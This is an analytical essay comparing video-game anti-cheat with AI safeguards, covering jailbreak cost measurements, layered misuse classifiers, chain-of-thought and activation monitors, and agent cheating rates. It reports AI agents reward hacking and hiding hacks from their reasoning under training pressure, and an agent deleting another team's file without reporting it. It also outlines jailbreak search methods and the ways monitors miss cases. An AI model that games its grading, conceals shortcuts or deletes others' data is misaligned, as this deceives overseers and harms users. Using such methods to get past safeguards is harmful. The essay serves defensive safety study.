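When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request as part of an attempt to copy the model, a weaker model answers it, so the copier collects less valuable training data. The copier also learns that Anthropic has noticed, because Anthropic said it would tell users whenever a fallback occurred. Valve similarly reveals that it has detected a cheater when VAC Live cancels a match immediately. A silent fallback could mislead copiers for longer, but honest customers would have no way to tell when the classifiers had flagged them by mistake, and the dispute over AI research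 had just shown how they might react.

### Verified professionals

Classifiers most often wrongly flag specialists in the blocked subjects, and a better threshold can only partly fix this. A security engineer testing her employer's network may send the same request as an intruder. To tell them apart, the company hosting the model needs information from outside the conversation, such as who the user is and where she works.

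Organisations can apply through Anthropic's Cyber and Life Sciences Verification Programs for models with fewer safeguards in their field. According to Axios, OpenAI reserves unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models for vetted researchers, government partners and companies. In late June, at the US government's request, OpenAI limited the initial release of its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners.

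The main objection is that these programmes favour established organisations. At Fable 5's launch, Mythos 5 went to partners that Anthropic had chosen in collaboration with the US government, and Penn gave no clear date for wider access. An independent researcher or a small foreign laboratory may have a good reason to use the model but little evidence to prove it. Anthropic replies that a fallback answer from Opus is much more useful than a refusal, though this does little for a drug developer who needs the stronger model. Anthropic also says that it is widening the programmes while making the classifiers more precise. This claim has some support, since the biology filter did become narrower and both programmes now accept applications.

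Verification also establishes only who received the account. If someone steals a verified engineer's credentials, the thief gets the version with fewer safeguards, and the company has to detect the theft from changes in how the account is used. Verified accounts therefore need at least as much monitoring as ordinary ones.

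## What it costs to defeat a safeguard

No combination of the checks described so far keeps every attacker out. Collins and colleagues found cheats on sale for all 11 games they studied. The December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes universal jailbreaks for every AI system the institute had tested. We therefore can't tell a strong defence from a weak one by asking only whether anyone has beaten it.

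How much money, time or skill it takes to defeat a safeguard is more informative than whether it can be defeated at all, because many would-be attackers give up when an attack takes more than they have. Developers design safeguards with this in mind. In its safety documentation for GPT-5.6, OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and aims to make finding one take considerable time and effort.

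### Shops for cheats

Researchers can measure this cost in games because cheat sellers advertise openly. Collins and colleagues started with about 20 sites from web searches and added similar ones until they found no more. They left out sites with few visitors, as well as Chinese and Korean sites, partly because those countries have laws against cheat software. The remaining 80 sites worked like ordinary online shops, selling subscriptions, usually taking credit cards and often publishing customer reviews. Most also had a status page listing which cheats were currently working.

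The researchers estimated sales by multiplying each site's traffic by its average monthly price and by the share of visitors who typically buy from an online shop, 0.7% to 4%. This gave 30,000 to 174,000 customers a month, who together spent $12.8 million to $73.2 million a year. The method may underestimate sales. Payment records from a lawsuit showed that one site had sold 5,848 cheats for the game Destiny 2 in 19 months, while the same method would have given at most 3,699.

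Lawsuits have not closed the market for cheats. Bungie, the maker of Destiny 2, sued several sellers, and most stopped offering cheats for that game but stayed in business. Game companies therefore still depend on technical defences.

### Fourteen tests on eleven games

In late 2023, Collins and colleagues ran 14 tests on the anti-cheat systems of 11 popular shooters. Most of the tests used harmless code to imitate one part of a cheat, such as altering a game file or inserting code into the running game or the kernel. Others checked whether the company banned accounts and could recognise a banned player's hardware. The researchers ran the tests in the game's menu and during play, and gave the system up to two full matches to respond.

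They ranked the games by how many tests the anti-cheat system stopped and how severely it punished the player. They then collected cheat prices from 21 of the sites and followed the status pages of nine sites for 37 days to see how much of the time each cheat worked.

| Game | Strength rank (1.1 is best) | Anti-cheat on the player's computer | Mean uptime of cheats | Cheats tracked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
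| Valorant | 1.1 | Kernel, from startup | 50% | 17 |
| Fortnite | 1.2 | Kernel | 69.8% | 29 |
| Battlefield 2042 | 2.1 | Kernel | 87.7% | 9 |
| Rainbow Six Siege | 2.2 | Kernel | 83.3% | 16 |
| The Finals | 2.3 | Kernel | 83.4% | 17 |
| Overwatch 2 | 2.4 | Ordinary program | 73.8% | 10 |
| Apex Legends | 2.5 | Kernel | 77.2% | 25 |
| Call of Duty: Warzone | 2.6 | Kernel | 72.4% | 15 |
| Counter-Strike 2 | 3.1 | Ordinary program | 86.2% | 11 |
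| Team Fortress 2 | 3.1 | Ordinary program | 100% | 1 |
| Battlefield 1 | 3.2 | No separate program | 98% | 3 |

Stronger anti-cheat went with higher average cheat prices (a correlation of 0.948) and lower uptime (−0.765). A correlation of 1 or −1 means that two quantities move in perfect step, in the same or opposite directions. The number of players had almost no correlation with price (−0.101), so sellers were not simply charging more for cheats in popular games.

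The two effects compound. A $60-a-month cheat that works every day costs $2 a day. If it works only half the time, the customer pays $4 for each day it works.

### Client-side checks do better than expected

These results count against the simple argument that client-side checks must fail because the cheater controls the machine. Cheats for Valorant, which had the strongest client-side defence, worked only half the time. Cheats for Battlefield 1, the study's control, which relied on FairFight's server-side statistics, worked 98% of the time.

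Most cheaters are weaker than the textbook attacker this argument assumes, because they buy a finished product. A product that required each customer to modify the operating system would be hard to sell.

Running in the kernel was not enough by itself. Warzone's anti-cheat system ran there and still missed every kernel-level test. Overwatch 2's system ranked higher without running in the kernel, and cheats for the game were expensive. Blizzard banned accounts for fairly minor offences and required a new phone number for each new account, so getting caught had worse consequences.

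However, the comparison is unfair to server-side detection. The researchers' harmless code did not aim or shoot, so FairFight and Counter-Strike 2's VACnet had nothing suspicious to detect. Uptime may also fail to reflect the effect of these systems, because a seller can list a cheat as working while the game company is banning its users. Battlefield 1's result shows that server-side statistics did little to keep cheats off the market, but it does not show how many cheaters FairFight caught.

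The study also covers only 11 games, which differ in many ways besides their anti-cheat systems. Collins and colleagues tracked three cheats for Battlefield 1 and one for Team Fortress 2. The uptime result depends heavily on the games at the top and bottom of the ranking. Among the six games in the middle group, cheats for the better-protected games actually tended to work more of the time.

The price correlation uses averages for each game. Individual prices varied too much between sites to show a clear pattern, with one seller charging an average of $13.80 a month and another $128.02. Two of the minor correlations appear to have the wrong sign. The study reports that older games had more expensive cheats (0.443) but weaker anti-cheat systems (−0.297). If those figures cover the same games as the 0.948 correlation between price and strength, it is mathematically impossible for all three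 to be correct. The main results do not depend on those two correlations.

Updates to The Finals are better evidence of cause and effect. Half of the cheats the researchers were tracking for the game went down within a day of one update. A few days later, the developer released another update, which mentioned changes to its anti-cheat policy, and five cheats went offline for two to seven days before the sellers brought them back. For every game except Rainbow Six Siege, at least one cheat worked throughout the 37 days, so a customer who chose well might have had no interruption.

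### The price of a jailbreak

Researchers can estimate what a jailbreak costs by attacking the models themselves. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Security Leaderboard* for FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California. They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, and made 1,000 random combinations from them. An experienced tester put together another 500.

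They tried these on hosted models with 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so they tested in three rounds:

- Each combination first faced eight requests per area.
- If it worked on at least half of them, it faced 24 more.
- If it again worked on at least half, it faced all 72.

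They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one area.

The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tester's combinations included 385 for Grok 4.5 and 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither method found any for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, or their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

FAR.AI calculates its headline cost by dividing the amount spent on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks found. That came to $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a cost of $24 for cyber, Grok's weakest area.

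The technical report also has a stricter estimate, for an attacker who wants one reliable jailbreak. This attacker tests combinations one at a time, checks each promising one on about 100 requests and stops at the first that passes. The estimate also accounts for many successful combinations being near copies of each other. Grok's cyber figure rises to $206, and chemistry becomes Grok's cheapest area to jailbreak, at $102. The order of the models stays the same.

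For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI could estimate only a minimum cost. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 would work. An attacker trying combinations at random should therefore expect to test at least 333, which FAR.AI estimates would cost more than $14,000. The minimum would have been about ten times as high if the researchers had tested 10,000 combinations without success. Because it depends on how many they tested, readers cannot use it to judge which of the two models is harder to break.

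It also applies only to this kind of search. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adjust an attack based on the model's responses, although these can be particularly effective against well-defended models. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Other features of the design bias the estimates in different directions. The automatic graders missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks that human reviewers identified, so the true number of successes is probably higher. The costs include only the fees for using the models, and apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. A real attacker might also lose accounts or attract police attention. Nobody checked whether the models' dangerous answers were correct, so the figures are for getting a model to comply, and getting useful help may cost more.

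FAR.AI promised to update the leaderboard as companies released new models. These figures are from July 2026, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have since released successors to the models that did best.

### Hours of expert work

AISI measures how long its specialists need to find a universal jailbreak. In 2024 and 2025 it tested two leading models, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. Finding a jailbreak took ten minutes for the first model and more than seven hours for the second, about 40 times as long. Once found, the attacks worked about equally well.

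The two times also reflect different work, because the testers broke the first model with a publicly known weakness but had to develop a new attack for the second. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop such an attack.

Protection varied even within one model. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) compared the five hours needed to defeat safeguards against biological misuse with the ten minutes needed for other harmful requests. AISI attributes such gaps mainly to how much work companies put into their defences. In a public competition it ran with the security company Gray Swan, models' general ability explained only about 10% of the differences in their resistance to attack.

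AISI's results for GPT-5.5 show how much the measurement method matters. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for cyber misuse. When Timm and colleagues later tested GPT-5.5, none of their 1,500 combinations produced one. OpenAI had updated its safeguards in the meantime and may have fixed the weakness, though AISI could not verify the final version. A skilled person can also find attacks that a fixed list of ingredients does not contain. Six hours of that person's time would cost less than $14,000 at any rate up to $2,300 an hour.

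### Which layer did the work

Anthropic and OpenAI both surround their models with classifiers and probes, and both did well on the leaderboard. Their scores can't show whether these external monitors are what makes the models expensive to attack, because the leaderboard tests each company's whole system. When a jailbreak fails, the cause may be a trained refusal, a classifier or both.

Timm and colleagues recorded how often each company's system blocked a request that used no jailbreak before the model produced an answer. This table combines those rates, averaged over the two sets of requests, with the stricter cost estimates.

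| Area | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 39%; $102 | 1%; $307 | 1%; over $14,200 | 100%; over $14,200 |
| Biological | 82%; over $14,200 | 99%; over $14,200 | 90%; over $14,200 | 100%; over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6%; $136 | 0%; $393 | 11%; over $14,200 | 100%; over $14,200 |
| Explosives | 0%; $164 | 0%; $316 | 8%; over $14,200 | 100%; over $14,200 |
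| Cyber | 0%; $206 | 0%; $581 | 88%; over $14,200 | 100%; over $14,200 |

Biology is the only area where all four systems blocked most plain requests, and the only one where the random search found no universal jailbreak for any of them. This supports the use of external filters. It also means that the announcement overstates the results when it claims $58 was enough to extract harmful information from Grok in every area.

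GPT-5.6 Sol's system blocked only 1% of plain chemical requests before the model answered, yet no universal jailbreak worked there either. Some other layer must have stopped those attacks, possibly the model's refusal training or a monitor that acts while the model is writing.

OpenAI's own tests suggest that training can make a model much more resistant to jailbreaks. On a set of jailbreaks for cyber misuse, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5%. OpenAI credits new training techniques for the improvement. These refusal rates don't directly measure how much time or money an attacker would need.

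Adding another external check may contribute little. On a deliberately difficult set of cyber conversations, GPT-5.6's monitors caught 74.9% of the harmful cases when checking the prompt, 79.8% when checking the answer, and 80.6% overall. If the overall figure counts cases caught at either point, checking the prompt as well as the answer added less than one percentage point. The two checks would have caught about 95% together if their errors had been independent. Checking the prompt can still save computation, though, by stopping a request early.

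The best way to measure what each layer contributes is to turn some of them off. OpenAI let AISI do this in tests of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and also gave the testers versions of the model without some of its guardrails (OpenAI describes the arrangement). Repeating FAR.AI's search with one layer off at a time would show how much effort each layer adds for the attacker.

### How much failure a defender can accept

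A game can survive a lot of cheating. Riot reports cheaters in about 0.7% of ranked matches, and people still play. If a game's defences stop 99% of 50,000 would-be cheaters, the other 500 will spoil some matches, but the company can ban those players later. Doubling the price of a cheat is worthwhile if it persuades half the cheaters to stop.

For a biological attack, the important number is the chance that anyone succeeds. If 50 people seriously try to get a model's help with a weapon, and each has an independent 1% chance of getting what they need, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%. To lower that to 5%, the developer would have to reduce each person's chance to 0.1%. These people may also be harder to discourage than cheaters. Someone who wants to win at Valorant may balk at $100 a month, but $14,000 is little to a government or a well-funded terrorist group.

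OpenAI says it is less worried about a single response getting past one layer, because an attacker trying to build a weapon would probably need repeated, tailored help over many steps. Frequent refusals and bans would slow that work down. It makes a similar argument about cyberattacks, which can take dozens or hundreds of exchanges with a model. FAR.AI and AISI both concentrate on universal jailbreaks because an attacker has to find one only once, instead of finding a new jailbreak for each exchange.

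Other people can then use the same jailbreak, as they can a finished cheat. Once somebody publishes it, the next attacker needs almost no effort until the developer fixes the weakness. AISI's testers needed only ten minutes because they just had to find and apply something already public. Developers patch widely shared jailbreaks, so Timm and colleagues rebuilt the published ideas in new forms instead of copying them. A cheat seller has to advertise, which lets the game company buy a copy and study it, but someone planning an attack has good reason to keep a jailbreak secret.

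People attacking AI safeguards can also switch targets more easily than game cheaters can. Someone who wants to cheat in Valorant needs a cheat made for Valorant, and a cheaper one for Battlefield 1 is no substitute. Someone looking for dangerous help can try several models and use whichever complies first. Protection therefore depends on the easiest model to break among all those that are capable enough, including open-weight models whose refusals someone has already removed. Even if Fable 5's safeguards are hard to defeat, they offer little protection when an equally useful model has weaker ones.

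Strong safeguards on the most capable models can still delay misuse. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders learn of a new ability and when attackers can use it. Governments and companies can use this time to prepare. The buffer may be short for cyberattacks. In July 2026, AISI found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well on its cyber tests as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier.

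## When the model itself is the one being checked

The attackers discussed so far have all been people, but a model can also misbehave when its user wants nothing harmful. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent assigned to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several programming teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

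A classifier for dangerous requests would not have flagged this one. The agent's fault was a form of reward hacking, which means taking a shortcut that earns a good score without doing the job properly. A model may tamper with the program that scores its work, reach a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or cross a boundary it should have respected.

An in-model safeguard against cheating is the model's own disposition not to cheat, which training can leave stronger or weaker. The developer cannot find out how strong it is by asking the model. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that AISI gave five leading models cybersecurity tests, and all five took banned shortcuts. When AISI asked them about it afterwards, the models said in less than half of cases that what they had done was wrong.

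An external monitor plays the role of the game server and judges the model by its actions. Tool permissions can rule out some actions, much as a game server blocks a shot from an empty gun. For the actions that are permitted, the monitor has to estimate whether the model is cheating, as Valve's VACnet does with players.

### What a monitor reads

The most reliable evidence is the developer's record of the model's actions, such as the commands it ran and the files it changed. But the record may not be enough to determine whether an action was cheating. AISI counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the task's scope or does something the rules explicitly prohibit, so the monitor needs the scope and the rules as well as the record.

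The US standards agency NIST encountered this difficulty when it searched old test records for cheating. One of its categories is solution contamination, in which an agent solves a task using information the test was not supposed to provide. Opening a web page may be ordinary research in one test and cheating in another. NIST used software to review the transcripts and had people confirm every successful case of cheating it reported, but warned that the software could have missed some.

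A reasoning model's chain of thought can make an ambiguous action much easier to interpret. If an agent edits a test file, it may be repairing the test or making a failing program pass, and its chain of thought may show which. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues monitored OpenAI's o3-mini on programming tasks. They found that a monitor that read the chain of thought could be far better at catching reward hacking than one that saw only actions and outputs, even when the monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker model than o3-mini.

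OpenAI later built a larger set of tests to measure how much a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning. In some of them, researchers change something in the task and check whether the monitor can tell how the change affected the model's behaviour. OpenAI scores the monitor with a simple product:

score = share of real cases caught × share of innocent cases cleared

A monitor that catches 90% of real cases and clears 95% of innocent ones scores 0.855. One that guesses at random scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases. Monitors that read only actions and outputs again did far worse than those that read the reasoning. Longer reasoning also made models easier to monitor, so a developer can gain some visibility by using more computation.

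Game companies have no evidence like a model's chain of thought, because a player using a wallhack doesn't send the server his reasons for watching a particular corner. But the model being checked writes the chain of thought, which can leave out what matters. A model that gives a false account of its work may not have written any plan to deceive. The last step in its chain of thought before the false report may simply be that it should now summarise what it has done.

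Activation probes do not need the model to put anything into words. But training one to detect misconduct requires reliably labeled examples, and the developer may have few of the kinds it most wants to catch. Each source of evidence has a different weakness, which is a good reason to use more than one. AISI's cheating monitor, for instance, reads the full sequence of a model's reasoning and actions, and labels both individual actions and the whole attempt.

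### How a doubtful case moves up

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a monitoring system with four automated layers. In order, they are activation probes, a reviewer model, an investigating agent, and an automated investigation. People handle the response, aiming to step in before an incident gets worse.

The layers run in this order because probes use little enough compute to run on everything, while an investigation may require searching through logs and reconstructing what an agent did over several hours. Suppose a company's agents take ten million actions a day, and each of the four layers passes on 1% of what it receives. The reviewer would receive 100,000 actions, the investigating agent 1,000 and the last automated stage ten. On most days, nothing would reach a person.

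Such a chain can also lose real cases at every step. If each of four layers correctly passes on 90% of them, only about 66% reach a person (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656). The first layer therefore has to flag cases broadly, and the company needs a way to find the real cases that the whole chain missed. OpenAI audits its current internal traffic and tests the monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks.

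Google DeepMind's safety approach of April 2025 has a similar structure. The first line of defence is to train a model that does what its developers intend. The second is to limit the damage if that training fails, by monitoring the model and controlling what it can access. If the monitor cannot determine whether an action is safe, it should reject the action or flag it for further review.

This works only if the monitor is unsure about the cases it would get wrong. If it is confident but wrong, it doesn't pass the case on. Anthropic's monitor made that kind of mistake with Claude Mythos 5, when the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify a real target as part of a simulation.

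The system also has to cover every place where a model works. Outside testers found gaps in an earlier version of OpenAI's system, including unmonitored reinforcement learning runs. These gaps matter because a model can learn to cheat during training. OpenAI now monitors every such run, and every evaluation, for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

### Google's training accident

In October 2026, Google described a case in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The model was being trained with reinforcement learning, which makes behavior that lowers the score less likely. A model in this position can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing less about them.

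Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examines the effect in a small training run that did not contribute to any released model. Over the course of the run:

- features of the model's solutions that are associated with reward hacking became 26% more common;
- hacking-related terms in its reasoning became 61% less common;
- the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

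The 61% fall is in the use of telltale words, and a model can mention a hack with fewer of them. The share of hacks that the model mentioned at all fell much less, from 88.8% to 63.6%. At the end of the run, a monitor that read the reasoning could still have found a mention of the hack in most cases.

The three figures are more worrying together than separately. Suppose the model made 1,000 hacks in a given period at the start, and hacks then increased by the same 26% as the associated features. It would make 1,260 in a similar period at the end. The number it mentioned in its written reasoning would fall from 888 to about 801, while the number it did not mention would rise from 112 to about 459. A company that counted only the mentioned hacks would report a fall of about 10%, even though the total had risen by 26%.

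In a comparable run that Google did after removing this visibility of the thoughts, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model's silence about hacking, but not that it caused the extra hacking, which may have come from ordinary rewards for finishing the task. The result comes from a single small run, and a larger model or a longer run could give a different result.

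A small calculation explains how a penalty on cheating can produce silence. The model's average reward for a shortcut is roughly:

reward for a finished task − chance of a penalty × size of the penalty

Suppose a finished task earns one point and the penalty for a shortcut subtracts one. If the penalty falls on 90% of the shortcuts that the model mentions, they earn 0.1 points on average. If it falls on only 30% of the shortcuts that the model doesn't mention, they earn 0.7. An honest attempt at a difficult task that succeeds half the time earns 0.5 on average. Training then favours unmentioned shortcuts over both mentioned ones and honest attempts, although nobody wanted this and it can happen without the model planning it.

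### Keeping the verdict out of training

Cheat sellers also keep whatever escapes detection, though Valve's delayed bans and secret criteria limit what they learn from each attempt.

A penalty during training, by contrast, gives the detector's verdict on one attempt after another, and the training process adjusts the weights after each batch. No cheat seller gets feedback that fast or that complete. The developer in effect supplies both the detector and the computing power needed to train the model to evade it.

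Developers should therefore use a monitor to find misconduct but keep its verdicts out of the reward. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) present the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI, writing about its own monitoring, likewise says that monitoring agents without giving them an incentive to hide or evade is a design problem.

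Baker and colleagues tested adding a chain-of-thought monitor to the reward. Light training pressure made the agents more capable and better behaved, but under too much pressure they kept cheating at a significant rate and stopped revealing it in their reasoning. A developer who follows the rule against such training therefore gives up a real improvement at the start. That sacrifice seems worthwhile, because it is hard to tell from the reasoning alone when the improvement has turned into concealment.

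A developer who finds cheating can still act on it. If a programming task rewards agents for editing the tests, the developer can lock the tests or penalise the shortcut using only the finished work as evidence. Such penalties teach the model something about what checks on finished work can detect, so these checks may lose some of their value too, but the reasoning remains an independent source of evidence. Google could measure the silent hacks because it could recognise them without relying on what the model wrote.

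No developer can keep the monitor's findings completely separate from training. If a company trains eight versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest flags, it might choose a version that hides its cheating well. This selection pressure is far weaker than a penalty on every attempt, because the company makes one choice among eight instead of many thousands of small adjustments. A company can reduce it further by keeping one monitor in reserve and never using it to choose between versions.

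Written reasoning may become less informative even if every developer follows the rule. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two warning signs. The first is how well a model can solve problems without writing any reasoning, since a monitor cannot read unwritten steps. The second is how well a model can control what appears in its reasoning. Models that were better at predicting text in pretraining, or that had certain changes to their architecture, could do more without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase a model's control over what it writes in its reasoning.

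OpenAI calls both signs imperfect, and a model that can shape its reasoning will not necessarily do so to hide anything. OpenAI still concludes that models will be harder to monitor this way as they become more intelligent. Such changes can also go unnoticed for some time. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its reasoning than any other current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark that measures it did not yet exist.

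### Models that rarely cheat

The case for working on the model's disposition instead is that models already differ greatly in disposition. On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. For each of 20 models, the tracker gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, the scenarios use 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times.

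The last column of this table is a calculation, which assumes a monitor that stops nine cheating runs in ten.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Left after a monitor that stops 90% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 0.08% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | 0.41% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | 0.80% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% | 1.9% |
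| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | 6.3% |

Gemini 4 Neon with this monitor would cheat as often as GPT-6.2 Astra without one. The monitor would have to stop almost 99% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's cheating to bring it to the same rate. A customer would reduce cheating more by choosing Astra over Flash than by adding most monitors to Flash. Google's three models in the table also differ widely from one another, with cheating rates from 8.0% to 62.8%.

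The exact ranking of the top models matters less than the gap between the top and the bottom. A model that cheated in one of its five runs of a single scenario, and never in the other 24 scenarios, would score 0.8%. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them, but a capable model may still recognise that it is being tested.

A low cheating rate in one set of tests doesn't guarantee a low rate in another. The seven models that cheated least on Gray Swan's tests all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, but earlier models from the same companies were among those that broke the rules in AISI's cybersecurity tests. AISI's figures are lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some cheating. Google's tests of Gemini 4 Argon also gave mixed results. Dragan and Popa report that the model did not sabotage safety monitoring when researchers gave it tempting chances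 to do so, but that in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

Even a cheating rate of 0.8% leaves a monitor with work to do. If a company ran 100,000 agent tasks a day, with as many chances to cheat as in Gray Swan's scenarios, 800 runs a day would involve cheating. A model with a good disposition leaves the monitor fewer cases to catch, but it also makes the monitor's job harder in one respect, because a larger share of flags will be false when cheating is rare.

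### Where a model differs from a player

Prevention is a much more realistic aim for an AI developer than for a game company, because the developer can retrain the model. A game company cannot change what a player wants, so it bans him, makes his cheat more expensive or puts him in worse matches, and hopes he stops.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks, whose persistence helped it solve hard problems but also gave it more opportunities to do things nobody wanted. During limited internal use, the model failed in new ways that the tests before deployment had not caught. OpenAI paused access, then used the failures to design new tests and improve the model's training.

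Retraining works best when the developer knows what caused the behaviour. Reinforcement learning can make a trait more common even if nobody meant to reward it, as happened with silent hacking in Google's run. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research helped write, proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait spread. With such measurements, a developer could remove the cause of a bad trait instead of penalising its visible signs. The framework appeared only in December, so it is too early to say how much it will help.

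Another difference, which helps the developer even more, is that all copies of a model have the same weights. One copy's misconduct is therefore evidence about the rest, whereas catching one cheater reveals little about the next player. A developer can also put the model back into the same situation a hundred times, change one detail and count how often it misbehaves. Valve cannot test a suspected aimbot user this way. The drawback of sharing weights is that every copy has the same faults, so many agents may make the same mistake on the same day.

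The comparison with a game server is weakest when the monitor is a language model. The program that counts ammunition has nothing in common with the player, but a monitor may have been trained on much the same text as the model it checks, perhaps by the same company, and may accept the same bad excuse. OpenAI used its own GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor in its tests of written reasoning. The models in AISI's tests often failed to call their own cheating wrong, so they may not always recognise it in a similar model.

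Developers can reduce this risk by giving the monitor exact written rules, so that it does not have to rely on its own idea of cheating, and by checking it against human judgement. AISI revised its monitor several times to reduce false positives, then tested it on cases of cheating that people had identified, to estimate how many it missed. Developers can also use an older, weaker monitor, whose faults they have had longer to learn. Baker and colleagues showed that this can work, but their monitor, GPT-4o, did well partly because o3-mini wrote out its reasoning in plain language. If newer models write down less of what matters, a weak monitor will become unreliable sooner than a strong one.

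The developer also runs both the model and the monitor. Carmack told Quake players in 1999 that they had to trust whoever ran the server, and the public has to trust an AI company in the same way. The company chooses what the monitor looks for, sees the results first and decides which ones to publish. Because it earns money from the model, it has a reason to prefer harmless explanations of those results.

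OpenAI has partly addressed this. In September 2026, it published six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months, along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how it will investigate and disclose further cases. The framework is voluntary, and outsiders cannot tell from it what the company has missed or left out.

In November, OpenAI began letting outside assessors work on its premises to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the assessors as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They work in a secure environment and can talk to employees. The arrangement includes cooling-off periods and rules for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results.

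This is more than game companies usually offer, since few outsiders can check their detectors' error rates. But the assessors are on OpenAI's premises at its invitation, and OpenAI still controls the machines, the logs and the model.
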